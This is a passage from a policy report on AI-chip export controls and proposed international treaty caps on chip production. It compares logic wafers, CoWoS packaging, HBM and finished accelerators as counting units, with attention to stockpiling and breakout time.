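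About $1 billion of the $1.7 billion fall came from lower world HBM sales, which dropped from $7.5 billion to $6.5 billion between the quarters, as one would expect if Chinese buyers had brought purchases forward. The other $0.7 billion or so came from the four designers buying more. Quarterly figures are uncertain, but a change this large is unlikely to be an error in the model. The fall overstates how much China's access to memory shrank, though, because Epoch AI attributes the HBM inside H20s to NVIDIA.

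Patel and colleagues describe the controls as covering only memory more advanced than HBM2E, but the limit in the rule text covered every stack then in production. Buyers' behaviour also fits the rule text better. According to Epoch AI, the stockpile was largely HBM2E, and buyers would have had no reason to hurry if HBM2E had remained legal to buy.

The bureau chose to delay the HBM restrictions by a month, while applying some other parts of the rule immediately. A shorter delay might not have prevented all stockpiling. Patel and colleagues also blame the government and the press for signalling the restrictions many months ahead, and Samsung had already supplied over four million stacks, not counting those sold in the final rush. Negotiating a treaty would probably take longer and be more public than drafting an export rule, which would give buyers and sellers more time to build stockpiles.

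### How the January 2025 rule identifies a chip

Six weeks after the HBM rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security addressed a problem with logic chips. A foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs, often cannot tell whether a customer's chip is a restricted accelerator. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains why. Customers may misstate a chip's performance, contracts may forbid the foundry to study the design file, and performance is hard to judge even from the file. A customer can also order modest dies and have another company combine them into a powerful package.

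In 2023, the bureau treated a product with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM as a warning sign. It later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limits, so in the new rule it presumed that any logic chip made on an advanced process was a restricted accelerator unless someone trustworthy showed otherwise.

A company could do this in three ways:

- The designer is on an approved list, which began with 33 companies, or meets the conditions for temporary authorisation.
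- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and the other embargoed countries, and confirms that the package has few enough transistors.
- One of 24 approved packaging companies, including ASE, Amkor, Intel and Samsung, confirms the same.

The limit is 30 billion transistors across all the dies in the package. For packages without HBM, it rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. The H100 has 80 billion. The absence of HBM thus counts as partial evidence that a chip is not an AI accelerator, but a chip over the limit is still suspect even without HBM.

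The bureau preferred these measures because companies can verify them. The foundry knows which process it used and can establish the transistor count with the packaging company. Foundries must also report quarterly on designers with temporary authorisation, including the quantity of each product sold to them. The bureau placed this duty on foundries because there are only a few of them.

The rule supports the case for counting at the packaging stage. American officials concluded that a foundry cannot identify an accelerator from what it knows about its own wafers, and treaty inspectors at a logic fab would face the same difficulty. But the rule relies on statements from companies that want to keep their customers, and it does not station anyone in the plants to check them. It was also a response to a leak that had already happened.

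### Huawei's bank of TSMC dies

Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls, according to Patel and colleagues. Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that the research firm TechInsights took apart several samples of the Ascend 910C and found an older type of HBM and dies made by TSMC.

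SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* estimates that the stockpile of dies was enough to make 800,000 Ascend 910Bs, which use one die each, and 1.05 million 910Cs, which use two. Those chips would need 11.6 million stacks of HBM, 3.2 million for the 910Bs and 8.4 million for the 910Cs. China had acquired about 13 million stacks, so the dies and the HBM would have run out at roughly the same time.

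SMIC, China's leading foundry, began to make more Ascend dies, and in September 2025 Patel and colleagues argued that HBM had replaced logic as the limit on Ascend production. They estimated that Huawei would ship 805,000 Ascends that year and could have shipped 1,175,000 with enough HBM. For 2026, they estimated that Huawei could make about 300,000 910Cs with the HBM it would have, and more than five million with enough HBM.

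They also note that in trade talks Beijing asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM but did not ask for access to TSMC or for lithography machines. This fits their argument, though Beijing may have left out the other requests because it expected a refusal. The forecast of five million depends on SMIC's yields and on how much capacity it would give to Ascend, neither of which outsiders can check. The article openly advocates tighter HBM controls, which is a reason for some caution about its largest numbers.

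They expected the foreign HBM to run out by the end of 2025, which was too pessimistic for Huawei. By their own shipment figures, Huawei would have used about two million stacks in 2024, if nearly all its chips that year were 910Bs, and 5.8 million in 2025. About five million would remain, before subtracting packaging losses and purchases by other Chinese chip companies.

### Ascend production in 2026

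Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascends in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. It divides the 2026 total by the source of the memory:

| Chip | Memory | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Memory other than HBM, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from the Chinese makers CXMT and XMC | 240,000 |
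| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The total matches a Wall Street Journal report of Huawei's expectations. The split is less certain, and its largest entry comes from a press report of Huawei's plans. If the split is about right, half of the chips use no HBM and only 16% use HBM made in China.

The number of chips rose despite the HBM controls, which Patel and colleagues had expected to prevent the increase, but the controls made many of the chips worse. Huawei's 950PR has the same computing die as its 950DT, but its memory supplies 1.6 terabytes per second instead of 4. It also has half the bandwidth of the older 910C. Huawei sells the 950PR for reading prompts, the task least affected by slow memory, and saves its scarce HBM for the 950DT. This suggests that Patel and colleagues were partly right to dismiss slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models, since Huawei still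 uses HBM where bandwidth matters most.

Whether the 950PR's memory counts as HBM depends on the definition. The American definition would exclude it if the memory covered more than 800 mm², because its bandwidth of 1,600 GB/s would then fall below the threshold of 2 GB/s per mm². The functional definition proposed earlier, with its limit of 1 terabyte per second for the whole package, would cover the chip if its memory is stacked DRAM in the same package as the logic. Epoch AI thinks the memory is probably similar to LPDDR but does not rule out a custom design closer to HBM.

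Stockpiled memory became somewhat less useful over time. The Samsung stacks do not fit the 950DT, so Huawei would have to keep making the older 910C to use them up. Epoch AI models the stockpile as exhausted by the end of 2026. Huawei would then depend on Chinese HBM, smuggling and slower memory.

Chinese HBM is still scarce. If each 950DT with Chinese HBM has 96 GB, as Epoch AI assumes, the 240,000 units contain about 23 million GB. Samsung shipped nearly five times as much in December 2024 alone. The estimate of 240,000 units for 2026 is close to what Patel and colleagues forecast a year earlier, when they expected CXMT to make about two million stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs.

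China is short of HBM even though CXMT already had capacity for about 250,000 DRAM wafers a month in September 2025. According to Patel and colleagues, CXMT had not installed the equipment to convert ordinary DRAM lines to HBM. An observer who counted only DRAM wafers would have greatly overestimated how much HBM China could make. The December 2024 rule restricted some of the missing equipment, including machines that etch the deep holes for the vertical connections in a stack. But CXMT had bought years' worth of tools in advance and could still get hole-etching machines from Japanese suppliers. The packaging companies JCET and Tongfu were also building capacity to stack CXMT's dies.

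Epoch AI expects NVIDIA's lead over Huawei in usable HBM to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. If this forecast is right, the controls will delay Chinese HBM by some years but not prevent it. They may also have pushed China to develop its own HBM faster, since Chinese chip makers lost their foreign suppliers and the state had already invested heavily in CXMT. China would have less incentive to do so if it accepted a cap, but a cap without China would leave out a fast-growing supplier.

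Huawei is still far behind NVIDIA in computing power. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at the equivalent of 880,000 H100s, under 4% of NVIDIA's 23 million. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of NVIDIA's through 2028. The HBM rule does not explain the whole gap, because much of it comes from NVIDIA's faster chips. Restrictions on lithography machines keep SMIC's transistors about half as dense as TSMC's, and even with unlimited memory an Ascend 950 would be only about half as fast as an H100.

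### The H200 supply condition

A later US policy requires counting components as well as defining them. A company seeking a licence to export the H200 to China must show that the exports will not reduce the semiconductor capacity available to US customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*. Epoch AI suggests testing this by calculating how many logic wafers, how many CoWoS wafers and how much HBM the exported chips use, and comparing those amounts with world supply.

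NVIDIA reportedly had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, which makes a convenient example. If an H200 takes up as much of a packaging wafer as an H100 and the yields are the same, the calculation gives these amounts:

| Component | Needed for 700,000 H200s | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | 13,000–22,000 | 0.3–0.6% of world 3–5 nm supply in 2025 |
| CoWoS wafers | about 26,000 | about 4% of TSMC's capacity in 2025 |
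| HBM | 99 million GB | the memory of about 343,000 B300s |

Exporting H200s that already exist uses no new components, so US customers lose something only if they would have bought those chips. For newly made chips, the effect on US customers depends on which component is scarce. In mid-2025, CoWoS-S had spare capacity, so an exporter could have truthfully shown that H200s, which use CoWoS-S, took no packaging away from US customers. But two H200s used nearly as much HBM, which was scarce, as one B300. The condition therefore makes sense only if the accounts cover all three components.

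Public estimates are too rough to detect a 4% effect on packaging, so officials would need production and inventory records from TSMC, the memory makers and NVIDIA. A cap would require much the same records, but from every accelerator maker and covering all of that maker's output.

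## Treaty proposals and breakout time: packaging and memory against logic wafers and finished chips

Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include caps on chip production, and neither settles what inspectors would count. The choice of unit matters for accuracy and also for breakout time, which is how long a party would need to build a dangerous amount of computing power if it cheated, or if it left the agreement and built openly. A unit that works well while everyone complies could still let a party legally collect most of the parts for a breakout.

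### What the proposals would limit

The more detailed of the two is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. Article VI of the draft treaty requires monitoring at every stage, from HBM and logic fabrication to assembly. Any plant that inspectors cannot monitor must stop making AI chips. Paragraph 7 lets the Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, limit "total annual production of AI chips". The limit should leave room to replace ageing chips and expand modestly, but prevent a build-up of spare capacity or stock that would shorten breakout time.

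The draft defines an AI chip as a specialised integrated circuit designed mainly for AI, and leaves the precise definition to an annex. A bare logic die arguably fits, so a B300 could count as two chips when its dies leave the fab and as one after packaging. The MIRI researchers already use a better unit, the H100-equivalent (989 trillion dense 16-bit FLOP/s), to decide which clusters need monitoring, because they consider operations per second more important than memory or other features. A production limit that counted chips would let companies replace four million worn-out H100s with four million Rubins, quadrupling the total speed. If the limit counted H100-equivalents instead, they could replace them with only about one million Rubins.

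Article VIII of the draft would also restrict research into faster or more efficient AI chips. If that worked, computing power per wafer or per stack would stop drifting, and every counting unit would become more reliable. But companies could still choose among existing designs, which differ a great deal.

The MIRI researchers cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the displacement of warships, as a precedent for numerical limits. The naval powers had to agree on a "standard displacement" that left out fuel. Naval architects then designed ships around that definition, and chip designers would probably do the same with the definitions in a chip treaty.

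Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that governments allocate production quotas to their manufacturers and license output above set thresholds. Chipmakers would log each batch of wafers in a tamper-proof ledger, and inspectors would compare it with factory output and shipping data. A chip would qualify as "high-performance" by its compute density, memory bandwidth or benchmark results, but the proposal leaves open how to count it against the quota. The proposal is based partly on the US Drug Enforcement Administration's annual quotas for controlled drugs, which depend on expected legitimate use. National quotas are harder to apply to accelerators, because one package can contain a Taiwanese logic die and Korean memory and belong to an American designer.

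Their proposal covers packaging and memory mainly by tracking the equipment used to make them. Its list of items to track has three tiers. The first includes the most advanced lithography machines, and the third covers equipment for making HBM and CoWoS-type packages, along with machines for hybrid bonding, which joins dies copper to copper without solder.

A newer plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, controls chip sales. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published it in 2026 as a scenario it recommends. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the two governments tell chip factories to supply only licensed customers, and both take part in the audits. Auditors could check sales by tracking finished accelerators. They would need a unit for measuring production only if the governments also wanted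 to limit total production.

### How much hardware a breakout takes

The hardware needed for a breakout depends on how much training counts as dangerous, and the proposed limits differ by a factor of a thousand. The table uses the strict training limits that Koopmanschap and Barten collected. It shows how many B300s would be needed to reach each limit in 30 days at 30% of their rated speed, and how many CoWoS wafers those chips would need at 15 packages per wafer.

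| Limit on a training run | Proposal | B300s needed | CoWoS wafers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | MIRI draft | 570 | 38 |
| 10²⁵ operations | Al Ramiah and colleagues | 5,700 | 380 |
| 10²⁷ operations | *A Narrow Path*; *Keep the Future Human* | 570,000 | 38,000 |

TSMC could package 38 wafers in minutes at its projected capacity for the end of 2026. No production count is precise enough to rule out a breach of the lowest limit, which existing chips could exceed anyway. A breach would not necessarily produce a dangerous system, because the MIRI researchers set that limit slightly below the scale of leading models in August 2025 to leave a margin for better algorithms. A production cap affects breakout time more if danger begins near 10²⁷ operations. Better algorithms also reduce the hardware required. The MIRI draft cites an estimate that the operations needed for a given capability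 fall threefold each year. At that rate, the 38,000 wafers needed to reach the highest limit would fall to about 1,400 in three years.

### Chips that already exist

A cap on new production would not affect the roughly 20 million frontier AI chips that already exist. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that on the order of a million chips will still have no known owner after further tracing, and they treat that number as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster. Astral Codex Ten reports that the AI Futures Project expects governments to find 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% of 20.2 million chips would be about 300,000.

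*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, partly because distributed training increasingly makes it possible to train one model across many sites.

The MIRI draft gives parties 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities. This helps prevent secret use, but a government that withdraws openly still has the declared chips on its own territory. Its breakout time for a large training run could be close to zero, unless other parties could disable the facilities. The MIRI researchers accept this risk to preserve the benefits of current AI. They estimate that if governments decommissioned all AI chips and the supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure.

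A cap does affect the stock over time, because chips wear out or become too expensive to run. If they last five years, keeping 20.2 million in service takes about four million new ones a year. UBS forecast that NVIDIA alone would ship 7.4 million GPUs in 2026, so even a cap at replacement level would cut production deeply. A cap below that level would shrink the declared stock, and any hidden chips would become a larger share of the world's computing power.

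### How quickly each stage could grow

TSMC's CoWoS capacity has roughly doubled each year since 2024, and no other stage has grown as fast. This is the main reason to think that a party could rebuild packaging first, either in secret or after withdrawing. Company announcements give some idea of how long new plants take:

| Plant | Stage | Timing | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Tainan, in a former Innolux display factory | Packaging | Bought in August 2024, with tools reportedly arriving by spring 2025 | About $530 million for the building |
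| Amkor, Arizona | Packaging | Construction from October 2025, production planned for early 2028 | $7 billion for the whole campus |
| SK Hynix, Indiana | HBM packaging | Announced in April 2024, production planned for 2028 | $3.9 billion |
| SK Hynix, Cheongju | DRAM for HBM | Construction from April 2024, completion planned for November 2025 | More than 20 trillion won (about $15 billion) |
| TSMC, Arizona, first fab | Logic | Construction from 2021, volume production in late 2024 | $12 billion in the original plan |

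The cost figures cover different things, so only the broad pattern is reliable. A packaging company with an empty cleanroom can probably add a line in about a year, since the tools take seven to nine months to arrive. A new packaging plant takes more than two years, which is closer to the time for a logic fab than you would expect from how fast CoWoS grew. TSMC expanded quickly because it already had buildings, trained staff and a working process.

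The stages differ more clearly in equipment than in construction time. Leading logic fabs need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML makes. HBM makers need machines for etching, grinding and bonding. A few companies dominate some of these steps, including Disco of Japan in grinding and Hanmi of South Korea in bonding, but none has a monopoly like ASML's. Packaging uses many of the same kinds of machines as HBM production, plus older lithography machines sold by several companies, including China's SMEE.

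Koopmanschap and Barten judge that covert fabs cannot make frontier AI chips today, because such fabs are too large and complex to build in secret. That judgement applies less easily to packaging, because a line that handles 2,000 wafers a month, about a seventh of TSMC's CoWoS capacity at the end of 2023, could go into an existing electronics factory. The best chance to detect such a line is probably when its operator buys the tools. The MIRI draft counts advanced-packaging machines as AI chip manufacturing equipment, and both Council members would have to approve any transfer, even within one country.

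Construction time matters less if the plants already exist. Suppose TSMC had machines for 130,000 CoWoS wafers a month when a treaty limited output to its level at the end of 2024, about 37,500. Each month, the idle machines could process more than 90,000 wafers, enough for about 1.4 million packages of the B300's size. TSMC could probably restart them within weeks if it kept the staff. To lengthen breakout time, a treaty would have to remove machines as well as limit output.

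Logic fabs are the hardest part of the supply chain to build from scratch, but existing ones are among the easiest to convert to AI chips. A fab that makes phone chips can make accelerator dies once it has the right masks, and a wafer takes about three or four months to process. A cap on accelerator wafers would leave all the phone and PC capacity running and available to convert. Ordinary DRAM lines are harder to convert to HBM. CXMT, for example, lacked the right equipment.

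A party can prepare logic dies, memory and packaging in parallel, so its breakout time depends on whichever takes longest. For a party with neither plants nor stocks, that would probably be the logic dies. If it had stored enough dies, it would wait for memory or packaging, and if it had also stored enough memory, it would wait only for packaging.

### A million stored dies

A cap that applied only to packaging would allow anyone to build a die bank legally. Suppose a country stores one million dies of the B300's type and sets up a hidden line that packages 2,000 CoWoS wafers a month. At 15 packages per wafer and two dies per package, it makes

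2,000 × 15 = 30,000 packages a month

and uses 60,000 dies. The bank lasts almost 17 months and yields 500,000 packages, equal to 1.14 million H100s. That is more than Epoch AI expects from Huawei in the whole of 2026.

The example ignores packaging losses, which could be heavy. If only 65% of the packages worked, as in the most pessimistic estimate for early Blackwell production, the country would get 325,000 accelerators and waste the rest of its dies and memory.

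Making the dies would take 22,000 to 38,000 logic wafers, depending on yield, which is 1% or less of the 3–5 nm wafers made in 2025. The bank in the example would also hold fewer dies than are normally on their way to the packaging plants. If NVIDIA ships 7.4 million GPUs in 2026 with two dies each, it uses about 1.2 million dies a month, and Epoch AI's production schedule leaves about four weeks between the logic and packaging stages.

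*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that state-of-the-art chips are hard to stockpile. As long as chips improve quickly, stored ones soon become outdated. A Rubin is four times as fast as an H100, so a stockpile of H100 dies has already lost much of its value. But an agreement that stopped chip development would stop this loss. The research restrictions in the MIRI draft would make computing power easier to count and stored dies more valuable.

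The usual reply to the die-bank problem is that the country must also obtain HBM. At eight stacks per package, the hidden line needs 240,000 stacks a month, and four million in total to use up the bank. If the country diverted them from current production, each year it would take the equivalent of 5% of the roughly 59 million stacks NVIDIA would need for its 2026 shipments. Inspectors would have a good chance of detecting a loss that large with a material balance, especially if a cap had already reduced legal production.

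The reply is much weaker if the country stored memory before the cap began. When China rushed to buy HBM ahead of the American controls, Samsung alone shipped an estimated seven million stacks, so a large country could realistically stockpile four million. It would probably have years to collect them while the treaty was being negotiated. Huawei was still using stockpiled HBM in 2026, so stacks remain usable for at least a year or two. Without packing materials, the million dies and four million stacks would take up about a cubic metre.

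Stored memory has to match the dies. A B300 die works with HBM3E, and fewer factories will make that type as the industry moves to HBM4. If a country stored only dies, there might later be nobody making memory for them. It could avoid this by storing both, or by storing dies designed for GDDR, which need neither HBM nor CoWoS.

At NVIDIA's rating of up to 1,400 watts each, 500,000 B300s would draw about 700 MW, before cooling and networking. A data centre that size would be one of the largest in the world, and intelligence agencies would probably find it. But Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a concealed facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, and the hidden line would fill one at the top of that range in about six weeks. A country could also store the accelerators, withdraw from the treaty and install them openly, so the hidden line would shorten its breakout time even without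 a secret data centre.

Inspectors could make a die bank harder to build by recording dies at the fab and requiring a matching delivery to a packaging plant. A treaty could also limit stocks to, say, two months of permitted production. This would prevent hoarding beyond normal needs, but at four million two-die packages a year, two months of production uses 1.3 million dies, which is more than the bank in the example and enough for a breakout. Stock limits would therefore have to apply to each country, with most of the dies kept where a party likely to withdraw could not seize them.

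### The four units compared

The table compares the units on the four criteria from the beginning of the report and on breakout time.

| | Logic wafers | CoWoS wafers | HBM | Finished accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can inspectors count it? | Yes, but they must check designs to find AI wafers | Yes, if they also check the scrap | Yes, at the final stack test | Yes, but unregistered units are easy to miss |
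| AI's share of use | About 10% of 3–5 nm in 2025; nearly 60% of 3 nm in 2026 | About 87% in 2025, with server CPUs arriving | About 90% in 2025 | All, if the list of models is right |
| Can designers avoid it? | No, every accelerator needs logic | Yes, with EMIB and other processes, unless the cap defines packaging by function | Partly, with SRAM, GDDR or LPDDR | Only with models missing from the list |
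| Does it track computing power? | Speed per wafer doubled from H100 to Rubin | Fairly steady since 2022, but stacking logic will change it | Speed per gigabyte varies ninefold among current chips | Yes, using each model's rated speed |
| Breakout if only this unit is capped | Slow to build, but phone-chip fabs can convert in months | Quickest to rebuild; dies and memory can be stored legally | Slower to rebuild than packaging; dies can be stored legally | All parts can be stored legally |

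CoWoS wafers do well in the first two rows and badly in the last. A packaging cap lets a party prepare the slower stages in advance, leaving only the quickest. HBM is somewhat better, because fewer companies can make it and a die bank is useless without it. Logic wafers have almost the opposite strengths and weaknesses to CoWoS wafers. They are hard to attribute to AI, but a party without an advanced fab cannot easily replace them, and a cap on accelerator wafers would stop parties from legally building up die banks.

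Finished accelerators are the best measure of computing power, but a cap on them alone gives the least warning of a breakout, because a manufacturer could comply while stockpiling parts that need only final assembly.

### Combining units

Since no unit does well in every row, a treaty could set the cap in one unit and use others to check it. For example, it could limit finished accelerators in H100-equivalents and have inspectors check the declared number against counts of packages and HBM stacks. Designers would gain nothing by changing memory per die or packages per wafer. Accelerators without HBM would also count if the treaty listed them, although counting HBM stacks could not reveal undeclared ones. This design fits the MIRI draft well because the draft already uses H100-equivalents and would monitor every stage. The design would still need limits on stored dies and HBM stacks.

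A treaty could also cap packaging and memory separately. The example below allows 100,000 CoWoS wafers and 300 million GB of HBM a year, and shows how much computing power each chip design could supply within those limits, in units of 10²¹ FLOP/s. It assumes a packaging yield of 97% for the H100 and 95% for the others, and that each wafer holds seven Rubins or 16 Blackwells.

| Accelerator | Packaging ceiling only | HBM ceiling only | Both ceilings |
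|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| B200 | 3.4 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| B300 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Rubin | 2.7 | 4.0 | 2.7 |

The highest total under both ceilings is 3.3, compared with 3.4 under the packaging ceiling alone and 4.0 under the HBM ceiling alone. Adding an HBM ceiling to a packaging ceiling therefore improves accuracy only slightly. Its main benefit is to make evasion harder, because a company that moved to an uncounted packaging process would still be limited by the HBM ceiling, and one that built taller HBM stacks would still be limited by the packaging ceiling. Neither ceiling would cover GDDR cards.

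Two ceilings can also accidentally allow a stockpile of HBM. If manufacturers used all 100,000 wafers for H100s, they would need 224 million GB of HBM. Memory makers could legally produce another 76 million GB, enough for about 264,000 B300s, and somebody could store it. Negotiators would have to adjust the ceilings together whenever the mix of products changed, or limit the stock of unused HBM.

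The MIRI draft already requires inspectors to monitor any cluster whose speed or memory exceeds that of 16 H100s, which have 1,280 GB. Five B300s have 1,440 GB, so they would need monitoring even though they are only about as fast as 11 H100s. The rule refers to "accelerator memory", which would include GDDR. A production ceiling on all accelerator memory would close one gap in an HBM ceiling by covering GDDR, but inspectors would have to distinguish memory for accelerators from memory for gaming cards.

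### The burden on Taiwan and South Korea

A cap on packaging or logic would fall mainly on Taiwan, and a cap on HBM mainly on South Korea. Under a cap, TSMC could use its logic fabs to make more phone and PC chips, but its CoWoS lines have fewer other customers. Korean memory makers could switch to ordinary DRAM at little loss for now, though they would have to renegotiate their long-term contracts.

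Producers might recover part of the loss through higher prices. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention OPEC, whose members limit production partly to support oil prices. If TSMC and SK Hynix held the production allowances, they could charge more for each wafer or stack. If governments auctioned the allowances to chip designers, governments would collect much of that money instead. Al Ramiah and colleagues also cite the US Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933, which paid farmers to grow less, as a model for combining payments with penalties.

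The allowances would also make customers compete for supply. IFP, an American think tank, argues that making new H200s for China in 2026 would very probably take capacity from US customers, because every leading US AI chip shares at least one scarce input with the H200. A cap would make that kind of competition permanent, since every accelerator allocated to one country would leave fewer for the others.

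Inspectors would do much of their work in Taiwan and South Korea, but neither would have a vote on the Executive Council under the MIRI researchers' initial proposal. The Council could invite other parties to its discussions or add members, though Taiwan's status makes including it harder. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts nuclear inspections through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the MIRI researchers suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

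The nuclear precedent shows that Taiwan can accept inspectors without signing a treaty. The MIRI draft would require more, because it relies on the United States and China each verifying compliance to its own satisfaction. For a packaging cap, Chinese officials might have to examine yields and scrap records at TSMC, which Taiwan would have strong security reasons to refuse. Inspectors from third countries could do the counting instead, but China would then have to trust their figures for the plants that package most of the world's accelerators.
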